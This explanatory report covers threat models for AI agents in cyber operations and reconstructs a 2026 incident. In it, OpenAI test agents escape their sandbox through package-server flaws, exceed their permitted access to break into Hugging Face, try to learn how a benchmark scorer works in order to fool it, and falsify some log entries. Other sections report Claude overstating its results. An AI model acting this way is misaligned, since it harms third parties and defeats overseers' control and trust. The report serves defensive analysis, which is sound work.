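# Threat models for autonomous AI agents in cyber operations: persistence, shared discoveries and chained attack paths

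## What a threat model is and what it assumes about attackers

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom, what that attacker can do, and which defences have to hold. Engineers write threat models for software, company networks and physical things like safes. Threat models matter because a defence can work against one attacker and fail against another. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, argued that the word "security" means little until one also asks two questions about the attacker, "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?"

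For most of the history of computer security, the assumed attacker was a person or a team of people. Worms and viruses could also attack on their own, but they repeated whatever their makers had built into them. AI agents fit neither description well. An AI agent is a language model (the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) running in a loop with tools, able to act over many steps. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about its objective, chooses an action, and feeds the result into its next decision. If the tools include a command line and a network connection, and breaking into something would serve the objective, the agent can do much of what a human intruder does.

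In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded in August that organisations should drop several assumptions about attackers. Whether that advice is sound depends first on where existing threat models make those assumptions.

### The vocabulary, in one small office

A hypothetical accounting firm with eight staff has a file server that holds clients' tax records, a reception computer, some laptops, and a program that copies the server to a backup service every night. The receptionist sometimes works from home, so the reception computer runs a remote-access program that anyone on the internet can reach.

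The tax records are the main asset, the thing worth protecting. The remote-access program sits on a trust boundary, the border between what the firm trusts and what it does not. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006), in *Threat Modeling*, a guide to the method Microsoft's engineers use, call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the exercise. For example, the firm probably trusts everything inside its walls, including a computer that accepts connections from the internet.

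A vulnerability is a flaw that lets something bad happen. *The threats to our products*, an internal Microsoft paper (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), defined it as "some unfortunate characteristic" that makes a threat possible. In the office example, the vulnerability is in the remote-access program, whose maker has issued a fix that nobody has installed. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability. The flaw would be a zero-day if someone had used it before the maker knew of it, when no fix existed.

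A credential is a secret, such as a password or key, that proves an identity to a system. A permission is what that identity may do once the system has accepted it. Either can be a weakness without the other. The firm's backup program logs in to the file server with a shared credential, a password that is also stored in a settings file on the reception computer. The program's account also has an over-broad permission, because it may read and change every folder but only needs to read them to make copies. Changing the password would not narrow that permission.

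Suppose someone gets in through the remote-access program and can come back later, which gives them a foothold. At first they have only the receptionist's rights and can't open the settings file. They then use a second flaw, which only someone already on the machine can exploit, to become its administrator. Turning limited rights on a system into greater ones is called privilege escalation. They read the backup password and log in to the file server, which gives them access to the tax records. Moving from one compromised system to another inside a network is called lateral movement.

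An auditor who graded the firm's weaknesses one at a time might well rank them all low. The reception computer holds no client data, the second flaw is useless to an outsider, the password never leaves the building, and the backup account belongs to a program that has caused no problems for years.

### Four ways to picture an intruder

The Microsoft method is called STRIDE, after six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (doing something and plausibly denying it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Kohnfelder and Garg set it out in a paper that, as Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE*, outsiders could not read for more than a decade. The analyst draws the system as processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, marks the trust boundaries, and checks each part for threats. Processes are subject to all six,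 stores and flows to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties to spoofing and repudiation. The method describes attackers mostly by their effects on these components. Hernan and colleagues do sometimes describe the attacker as a person, one who "will spend more time than you imagine" looking for flaws and may have a large number of machines. They warn that a fault with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring by accident still matters, because an attacker will arrange the conditions for it.

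Schneier's attack trees start from a goal instead. The goal is the root, and its branches are the ways of reaching it, each of which may have sub-steps. Some nodes are alternatives (OR) and some require every child (AND). Once each leaf has a value, such as the money or time an attacker would need, an OR node takes the lowest value among its children and an AND node takes their sum. For the accounting firm, with invented figures in hours of skilled work, the network route might take 6 hours to get into the reception computer, 20 to become its administrator, 10 to find the password and 1 to log in to the server. All four steps are required, so the route takes 37 hours. If deceiving an employee would take 60 hours, the value of the goal is 37, and removing the shared password raises it to 60. Schneier insists that the analyst match the tree to a particular attacker, with a certain skill, access,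 budget and appetite for risk, because this changes both the branches and the values. He notes, for example, that bored graduate students will usually not resort to bribery. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a handbook on securing servers, points out that money is a natural unit for an attacker who hires help, while time may suit one who is already a skilled intruder.

Lockheed Martin's defenders developed the kill chain against well-resourced groups that spend years trying to enter the same companies and agencies. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponisation (building the harmful file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The intruder has to complete all seven, so blocking any one of them stops the intrusion.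 The paper's best evidence is a case from March 2009. Two emails with booby-trapped PDF files arrived on consecutive days, and about three weeks later a third came with a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day. Lockheed's team still stopped the third, because the sender had connected through the same network address as in the second attempt and the hidden program was identical to the one in the earlier two. The model assumes that the intruder is a person, with "hands on the keyboard" once the connection is up, who has to reuse tools because making new ones each time costs too much.

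MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders have done, sorted by tactic (the purpose of an action, such as lateral movement) and technique (the means). *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. An entry for privilege escalation also records the permissions an intruder needs beforehand and the ones they end up with, so a reader can see how one step might make another possible. Strom and colleagues count this as the main advantage over STRIDE and the kill chain, which they consider too high-level to show how individual actions relate. The attacker in ATT&CK is a composite of named groups described in published reports. That composite is now changing, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted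 breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the additions to the October version.

### What the four methods leave out

These models all assume patient attackers. Hernan and colleagues expect endless searching, and Hutchins and colleagues expect campaigns that run for years. But the models don't consider what an hour of an attacker's time costs. The kill chain is optimistic about defence because it assumes intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep an operation affordable, which fits the groups Lockheed was watching between 2004 and 2010. If new tools had been cheap to make, the defenders in March 2009 might have had no familiar program to recognise. Hutchins and colleagues come close to conceding this, since they list the intruder's costs and benefits as a subject for further research. ATT&CK has a similar weakness. Strom and colleagues want to keep it to realistic threats,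 so they leave out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they bring little benefit or are difficult, and they judge difficulty by the people in the incident reports.

None of the four includes attention as a variable. An analyst who looks for the cheapest branch of an attack tree assumes the attacker has to choose. An attacker who could work on every branch at once could find the cheapest by trying them all. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, a newsletter essay on recent AI intrusions, writes that a human attacker runs short of time and attention, while an agent can pursue several approaches together and abandon failures with little loss. This is a commentator's reading of other people's incident reports, but it describes the gap accurately. STRIDE has the same gap in another form. Hernan and colleagues conclude that a data flow that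 never crosses a trust boundary deserves less effort than one exposed to the internet. This is sensible for a team with limited hours, but it means that the link between the reception computer and the file server, which the intruder used for lateral movement, gets the least scrutiny.

Threat models also make assumptions about how many attackers there are and whether they share what they find. Hernan and colleagues allow the attacker many machines but still write "he". ATT&CK's group entries have fields for aliases, techniques and software, but none for how many people are in the group or how they pass on what they find. The attack tree gives each step one value, as though each intruder started from nothing. In the accounting firm example, a second intruder who learned the password from the first would need only to get into the reception computer (6 hours) and log in to the server (1 hour),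 for a total of 7 hours instead of 37. Schneier tells analysts to recalculate as the values change, but this helps only once they know that somebody has the password. Human gangs share findings too. When many AI agents pass information to one another and build on each other's results, they are called an agent collective.

Some revision is already under way. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, mapped a year of real AI-assisted attacks to ATT&CK for the AI developer Anthropic, and they question whether technical sophistication or the range of techniques is still a good gauge of how dangerous an attacker is. MITRE also keeps ATLAS, a separate knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say that traditional models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack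 paths AI introduces. However, OpenAI's argument is about AI as the intruder, which ATLAS mostly does not cover.

### OpenAI's claim as four premises

OpenAI (August 2026), in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, ran the argument together in two sentences. Organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction, go in a straight line or stop at the limits of individual attackers; and agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that nobody notices when assessing each one separately. An attack path is a sequence of steps in which each step's result makes the next possible, ending at something valuable. Taken apart, the claim has four premises:

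1. A sophisticated cyber operation does not need continuous human direction.
2. It need not proceed linearly, one stage after another.
3. The attention and coordination limits of individual people do not bound it.
4. An organisation that assesses its weaknesses separately can miss the attack paths they form.

OpenAI's own agents caused the incident during an internal test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately off, so the company has records that no outside analyst of a criminal gang would get. It also has reasons to interpret the incident as evidence of a "critical shift in the security landscape". That explanation reflects better on the company than a badly contained test, and the report recommends deeper use of AI for defence, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI calls agent collectives a dramatic shift in attacker capability, then says in the next paragraph that they "do not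 rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Both can be true if agents take the same kinds of step as human intruders, only faster and in greater numbers, and that weaker reading is easier to defend.

An attack can break one of these premises without breaking the others. One person could direct a hundred agents all day and approve every move, which would overcome the limits of a single attacker's attention while keeping the operation under continuous human direction. An agent left alone for a week could go through Lockheed's seven phases in order. Human crews can return to an old lead, so a non-linear attack does not require AI. The premise that threats can be assessed separately was already in question before AI agents. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote in 1999 that in sophisticated attacks "one minor break-in leads to another". Hernan and colleagues admitted they could not show that components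 that are safe alone stay safe when joined, but still advised readers not to get too caught up in tracing follow-up consequences. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Thinker to Society* that an agent's own actions may likewise look harmless one by one and still add up to an unsafe chain.

The premises also require different kinds of evidence. One well-documented case would establish each of the premises that an attack can do without certain kinds of direction, order and attention. Advice to every organisation also requires some idea of how often outside attackers will have agents this capable. OpenAI expects them to have such agents soon, but that is a forecast. The premise about direction also depends heavily on what "continuous" means. If someone picks the targets in the morning and reads the results at night, the operation has no continuous human direction, but a human is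 clearly running it.

For the accounting firm, the assumption about attackers' attention probably matters most. The firm's four weaknesses have always formed an attack path, whoever the intruder might be. Hardly anyone with the skill to use it would spend 37 hours on eight accountants, and this has protected the firm, though nobody wrote it into a threat model.

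## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, step by step

Hugging Face had some of the same types of weakness as the accounting firm, and in July 2026 about 700 AI agents had days to work on them. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, from OpenAI, which ran the agents, and from three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' records. These sources agree on most of the sequence of events but disagree about what the agents were trying to achieve. All times below are in UTC.

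### The test

ExploitGym is a benchmark, or standard test, with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability and requires it to write a working exploit. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a string of data hidden in the target system. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any way other than through the exploit.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using them for serious hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection. Agents installed software packages through a server inside OpenAI's network running JFrog's Artifactory. The server could reach the internet to fetch packages, so the agents' isolation depended on it doing nothing else.

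Two OpenAI models took part in the attack. One was the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual filters. The other was a research model of about the same size, which OpenAI never meant to release and which was trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. They are the three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

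ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability, so many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. An agent stuck on one of these could pass only by cheating, and it had enough computing budget to run for days.

### May and June

The events leading to the intrusion began in training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent needed files from Google Drive to fill in a spreadsheet but had no way to open them. It tried and failed to make the package server fetch them, but found that it could write files to the server. Four days later, another agent was missing a file of protein data and left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the notes and began to answer, using the server as a message board. On 26 May, agents got the server to fetch pages from the internet for them.

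OpenAI reports that an agent also reached Hugging Face on 13 May, during a training run that had some web access, and searched there for the protein file using a user's credential that somebody had already exposed publicly. Reuters reported in September, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found signs of agents taking over two user accounts and sending oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, starting the same day. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents seemed to be looking for a way in, but they found no sign of a breach. OpenAI's spokesman replied that OpenAI had disclosed the 13 May event. The company had disclosed the use of the credential, but its August report doesn't mention the files.

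According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, training of the persistent research model began on 11 June. The model had access to the package server, including the messages earlier agents had left there. On 26 June, agents used a zero-day in the server to give their ordinary shared credential administrator privileges. Their traffic grew until the server went down on 4 July. OpenAI's staff then found the compromise, rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared credential, blocked the flawed function and reported it to JFrog. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

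### Out of OpenAI, 8 to 10 July

Less than two days after the rebuilt server went online, agents were reaching the internet again. OpenAI dates the first outside connection to just after midnight on 8 July, when an agent opened a public page listing software bugs. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that ran their sandboxes. One of them tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then used another flaw that JFrog didn't know about to get out through the package server, which OpenAI had connected to both sides of the network barrier.

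The agents next looked for a computer outside OpenAI where they could run programs freely. A customer of the cloud company Modal was hosting an application for CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The application ran code that people submitted and didn't require a login. On 9 July, an agent took control of the customer's container (a packaged environment for running a program), which became the agents' base. Modal says its own platform was not breached. Agents also used a password from a public archive of leaked text to store files in somebody's account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

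On the morning of 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face and posted them for the other agents. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, all with permission to upload files. Wijk and colleagues describe the same find at about the same time but count two. The difference hardly matters for the attack, which needed only one.

### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

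Hugging Face's website shows previews of the datasets that users upload. To produce them, programs called workers open files from strangers. These workers ran on the company's production systems, the live systems that serve customers.

At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, an agent's specially built dataset made a worker send back files from the machine it was running on, including production credentials. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*, a security vendor's guide to detecting such attacks, also lists the worker's source code among the disclosed files. That code may have helped the agents find the next flaw. At 16:07 an agent used a second weakness in dataset processing to run its own commands on a worker. Over the next day and a half, agents did the same on 41 production workers.

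Hugging Face uses the program Kubernetes to manage clusters of machines, each called a node. That evening, an agent on a worker got administrator rights over the worker's node. Shortly before midnight, an agent read a credential for the tool that controls access to the clusters, then used the credential to list about 54 systems it might connect to. The table shows the path from the package server to the source code.

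| Link | Type of weakness | What it yielded | Zero-day? | What would have broken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, 8–9 July | Flaw in a service shared by all agents | Indirect internet access | Yes | A server with no internet connection, stocked beforehand with approved packages |
| CyberGym application on Modal, 9 July | No login on a program that runs strangers' code | A base outside OpenAI | No | A login, and no outgoing connections for submitted code |
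| Hugging Face user accounts, 10 July | Credentials exposed in a public dataset | The right to upload datasets | No | Cancelling credentials as soon as they appear in public |
| Dataset processing, 11 July, 04:38 | Flaw that disclosed a worker's own files | Production credentials | Arguably | Keeping those credentials off machines that open strangers' files |
| Dataset processing, 11 July, 16:07 | Flaw that ran part of a dataset's settings as code | Commands on production workers | Arguably | Treating uploaded settings as data only |
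| Worker to node, 11 July, evening | Over-broad permission | Administrator rights on a production machine | No | Limiting workers to what dataset processing requires |
| Node to clusters, around midnight | Stored credential that a worker could read | Administrative access beyond the first machine | No | Storing the credential out of workers' reach |
| Private network (VPN), 11–12 July | Stored key that let new machines join | A connection from the Modal base into the internal network | No | Approval of each new machine |
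| Source code, 13 July | Stored key for the code repositories | Copies of four private repositories and the ability to edit one | No | Short-lived keys, each for a single repository |

The last column is partly inference. OpenAI eventually removed the package server from its test environment, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first public statement, reports that the company closed the dataset flaws, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. Nobody has tested the other suggested fixes against these agents. One of the records supports narrow permissions. A GPT-5.6 agent that broke into a different worker obtained its node's temporary credentials and tried to use them to read the cluster's other secrets, but failed because the credentials didn't allow it. Repairing a single flaw didn't achieve much at OpenAI in early July, however,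 because the agents found another within two days.

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running their first commands on one worker to administrative control of machines across several clusters in under 13 hours. The level of control varied. In one cluster, the agents had rights equivalent to an administrator's but could only read. In a connected test cluster, they started a container with full access to the underlying machine, and they then started a container in one more cluster. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an account by threat-intelligence analysts, describes the result as cluster administrator access across several clusters, which sounds worse than OpenAI's more detailed account.

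On 12 July the agents copied passwords and keys for databases, cloud accounts, the company's chat system and dozens of outside services. They also took benchmark material, and one agent used Hugging Face's signing key to forge an access token and download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file. Late that evening the hijacked Modal container joined the company's private network. Agents then downloaded source code and proposed a change to one private repository. The proposal alone started an automatic program that Hugging Face runs on new code. It was later closed, and the change never reached the live product.

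### Which links were zero-days

According to OpenAI, agents exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in the package server between 26 June and 13 July. Only one of them is on the path in the table. Agents used the June flaw to take control of the old server, which OpenAI then replaced, and used the other two against OpenAI's own systems. JFrog has since issued a release that fixes eight vulnerabilities OpenAI staff reported, according to Willison (2026).

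The two flaws in dataset processing are harder to classify. Nobody suggests that Hugging Face knew about them beforehand, so they fit the definition of a zero-day. But the term usually refers to flaws in products that many organisations install, and these were in a service that Hugging Face built and ran for itself. The company's account of them also changed. On 16 July it described both as ways to run code. Its later technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), distinguishes between them, and according to Elastic's summary the first only disclosed files.

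The remaining links were credentials left in public, a program without a login, stored keys and overly broad permissions, all ordinary exposures that an auditor could have found. The company concluded, in a passage that Willison quotes, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

### How big it was

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, contains 17,613 recorded actions, which the company sorted into about 6,280 groups. They run from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, about 108 hours. The forum user skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's estimate that the attackers spent about two and a half of those days inside its systems. The rest of the time went mostly on the base at Modal and on preparation. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging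 Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show how uneven the effort was:

| Date | Recorded actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The count includes only actions that Hugging Face could recover from its own logs and from logs on the hijacked Modal container. Agents that used other routes may have left no trace in either place, so the true total is probably higher. An action can be as small as listing the contents of a folder, so the count is a better measure of the attack's pace than of its damage.

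Hugging Face's logs also gave a poor idea of how many attackers there were. The company described an "autonomous agent framework" on 16 July and a single agent on 27 July. Wijk and colleagues, who had the records from OpenAI's side, found that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack. Much of the traffic came through the same hijacked container, which may be why it looked like one intruder. Any organisation attacked this way would have the same difficulty, and most would not have a second company able to tell them what had happened.

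At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. The attack might otherwise have grown larger. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that some outside process ended them, since the agents hadn't mentioned running out of budget. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, locking out the remaining agents on 13 July, but activity had already fallen a long way by then.

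The damage to customers was small for an attack of this depth. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, passes on the finding that the agents reached five customer datasets, which seem to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, along with technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. However, the agents had access to much more than they used.

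### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on Thursday 16 July. It had informed the police, and it didn't know which AI model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch because it was worried about its own data.

On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual requests involving accounts for the package server. Agents in another test were attacking OpenAI's own systems that day, partly with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs within six hours of the alert, though they had no reason yet to connect any of this with Hugging Face.

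OpenAI's investigators connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved in the Organization 1 account. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and the company replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in on its systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July, ten days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's machines.

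OpenAI relied heavily on its own records for its early reconstruction, though it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check the main findings. The Reuters report about May shows that the August version was incomplete. Hugging Face's reconstruction is limited because the company could see what the intruders did on its machines but not what they were trying to achieve. Hugging Face used a language model to read its logs because there were too many entries for people to read in the time available.

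Two other groups have studied what the agents left in public. The analysts in SC Media collected 510 files from two public repositories where agents had stored tools, results and stolen data. The files cover only eight and a half hours on the evening of 11 July, but the agents were moving from single workers to whole clusters during that time, and the files don't depend on either company's account. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September by eight investigators, is a longer reconstruction. It uses only public information, so it omits whatever the agents did through private channels.

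### What the agents wanted

Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that OpenAI first said the models had become "hyperfocused" on passing ExploitGym and had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. In August, OpenAI still described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers. Hugging Face also describes it as an attempt to cheat on the test, and the five datasets fit that explanation well.

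Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how their work would be scored. The agents could already get the answers, because within hours of making contact with one another they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any ExploitGym task. But they had also read the paper describing the benchmark, and they concluded from it that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified vulnerability. They needed to know how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Some hoped to find records of earlier test runs at Hugging Face, and others thought part of the scoring system might run there.

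The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and as far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The evidence for this motive is the agents' own written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 wanted task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the system had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough. The researchers say they had no time to check the labels carefully, and an agent looking for old records might have wanted them for either purpose.

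An interest in the scorer is still a better explanation than a search for answers, because it rests on what the agents wrote while they were deciding what to do. The list of stolen files fits both explanations. The Swarm traces investigators, who did not have access to that reasoning, found that agents had searched Hugging Face's internal chat for information about their evaluation. This fits an interest in the scorer, but agents looking for answers might have searched there too.

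Wijk and colleagues worked under terms that limit how far their findings can be relied on. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dates from 7 July or later. This excluded the events of May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards was also out of scope. They couldn't run the research model themselves, and they relied on the two companies for the technical details of the break-in. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by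 their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that the model made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no case of it misleading them on purpose, but couldn't rule this out. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments.

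The agents at Hugging Face were looking for clues about a system whose location they didn't know, which gave them a reason to keep going through credentials, private networks and source code long after they had the benchmark files. An intruder who wanted only the answers could have stopped after finding them. One of the main coordinators had agents search the company's network for a link to the machines that ran the agents' tests, but they found none. An analyst at Hugging Face listing possible attackers would have had little reason to include one whose target was somewhere else.

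## Who the adversary is and how much human direction it needs

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI wanted them to. The case supports OpenAI's first premise, that a sophisticated cyber operation does not need continuous human direction, about as strongly as a single case can. But it happened during a test with a very large computing budget. Most organisations worry more about outsiders who want something from them, so their threat models depend on how much of the work those outsiders still have to do themselves.

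AI agents can threaten an organisation in three ways. An attacker can use them as tools. An outsider can hijack an agent that the organisation runs. An agent can also exceed its task and break into a system without any hostile person being involved. Each needs its own entry in a threat model because they differ in their goals, their starting access, whether anyone can deter them and how an investigator would trace them.

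### People who use agents as tools

Attackers who use AI agents have familiar goals, mostly money and secrets. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's analysts found these attackers still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. However, threat models need to revise their assumptions about attackers' skill. According to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, ARTEX is an open-source program that coordinates several agents to probe a system's defences, and its user only has to supply a target and an objective. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

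The law can deter the person behind the agents about as well as it ever could, though it does not deter state-backed groups very well. Attribution has become harder in one respect. Lockheed's defenders recognised a returning intruder by its reused tools, but unrelated groups now use the same free ones. A defender who finds traces of one such tool, Cairn, learns very little about who used it. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes three security companies' findings about the tool. Amazon linked it to a Chinese-nexus operator who was attacking universities. Gambit Security traced it to thieves who compromised at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 payment card records. NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels, which it tied to three separate criminal groups.

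Victims' logs also rarely show how much of an attack a person directed, because a command looks much the same whether a person or an AI agent chose it. The best evidence comes from the attackers' side, when an AI company reads the records of its own service or an operator leaves a server open to the internet. Amazon, for example, found a Cairn installation that required no login and held the operator's prompts. The best-documented criminals are therefore the careless ones, who may not be typical.

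In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including major technology companies and government agencies. Irregular, a company that runs attack simulations for AI developers, writes in its commentary *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that people set the objectives and rough constraints, while the system they had built around Claude handled reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data collection.

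The operators did not direct the operation continuously, but they still had to come back regularly because Claude overstated its results. It claimed access it did not have and presented public information as a significant discovery, so the operators had to check whether credentials worked and whether findings were worth pursuing. Without their corrections, the operation would have wasted much of its effort. Irregular considers this checking one of the main practical barriers to a fully autonomous attack.

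The case calls for caution because the evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders largely have to take on trust. Those records cover only what passed through Claude. They would omit anything the operators did by hand or with another company's model, which would make the human share look smaller than it was. Irregular, which sells simulations of this kind of attack and so has a commercial interest in the subject, points out that such a group could spread its work over several AI providers, none of which would see the whole campaign.

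In a case from the second quarter of 2026, the person did most of their work at the start. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated an attacker, probably after money, who had compromised an organisation's cloud infrastructure. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that the attacker then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of other parties' credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning for vulnerable systems and fixed faults as they arose, without manual intervention. The six hours apparently exclude the original break-in, so this measures only how fast one person can exploit a foothold. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told The Hacker News (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise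 Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026) that criminals would "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found a similar division of labour on a larger scale and published its findings on 24 November in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026). According to the summary in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), the findings cover more than ten campaigns between July and September against targets in government, logistics, manufacturing, education and other sectors. In every campaign the attackers got in through a vulnerable web application, planted a web shell there (a hidden page that lets an intruder run commands on the server), and then handed the attack over to an agent.

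In one campaign the agent was active for 140 minutes across two days and ran about 800 different commands, an average of one every ten or eleven seconds. It got as far as mapping the victim's cloud systems, website and databases. Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands when a human was in control. An average and a median aren't exactly comparable, but the agent was clearly faster. In another campaign the agent ran more than 8,000 commands over 12 days, only about one every two minutes if it never stopped. Both agents probably sat idle for long stretches, and a person may well have decided when to restart them.

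### An operator who chose only the targets

The Cairn attack on the universities is the best evidence that agents can also get the foothold. It began on 8 September 2026. The operator gave the agents a list of addresses belonging to universities in East Asia outside mainland China and a goal, "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents failed for nearly a full day, spending about 16 hours attacking a database server that let anyone connect without logging in, then more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. According to Amazon, nobody told them what to try next.

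The agents finally got in through a zero-day in an application that helps analyse medical images. They took about 11 minutes to go from examining how it worked to writing files on the server. In a later session they gained full control of the machine.

The operator then stepped in for one session, connecting the agents to a second university's network and telling them to attack other machines there. Amazon's analysts think the attacker had used the same flaw to get into that network. This operator returned to widen an attack that was already working, whereas the GTG-1002 operators returned to check their agents' claims. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but if better models need less checking, the remaining human work would mainly be decisions such as whether to widen an attack.

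### What changed between September and November

Google's two latest reports on how attackers use AI seem to contradict each other. In the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it "has not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. On 16 November it reported that attackers had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time".

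Google found a set of cooperating agents called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out what the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it against sites that haven't installed the update. Google had previously described only partly automated scanning and exploitation, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than a laboratory exercise. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

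Several details limit the finding. Exploit_agent works on flaws that have already been found and fixed, which Google considers easier for language models because the material to search is limited, according to NTN24. A comment in a configuration file describes the project as a pilot. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network and keeping access to it, but Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* says only that these could support later activity, which doesn't show that the agents carried out those later stages alone.

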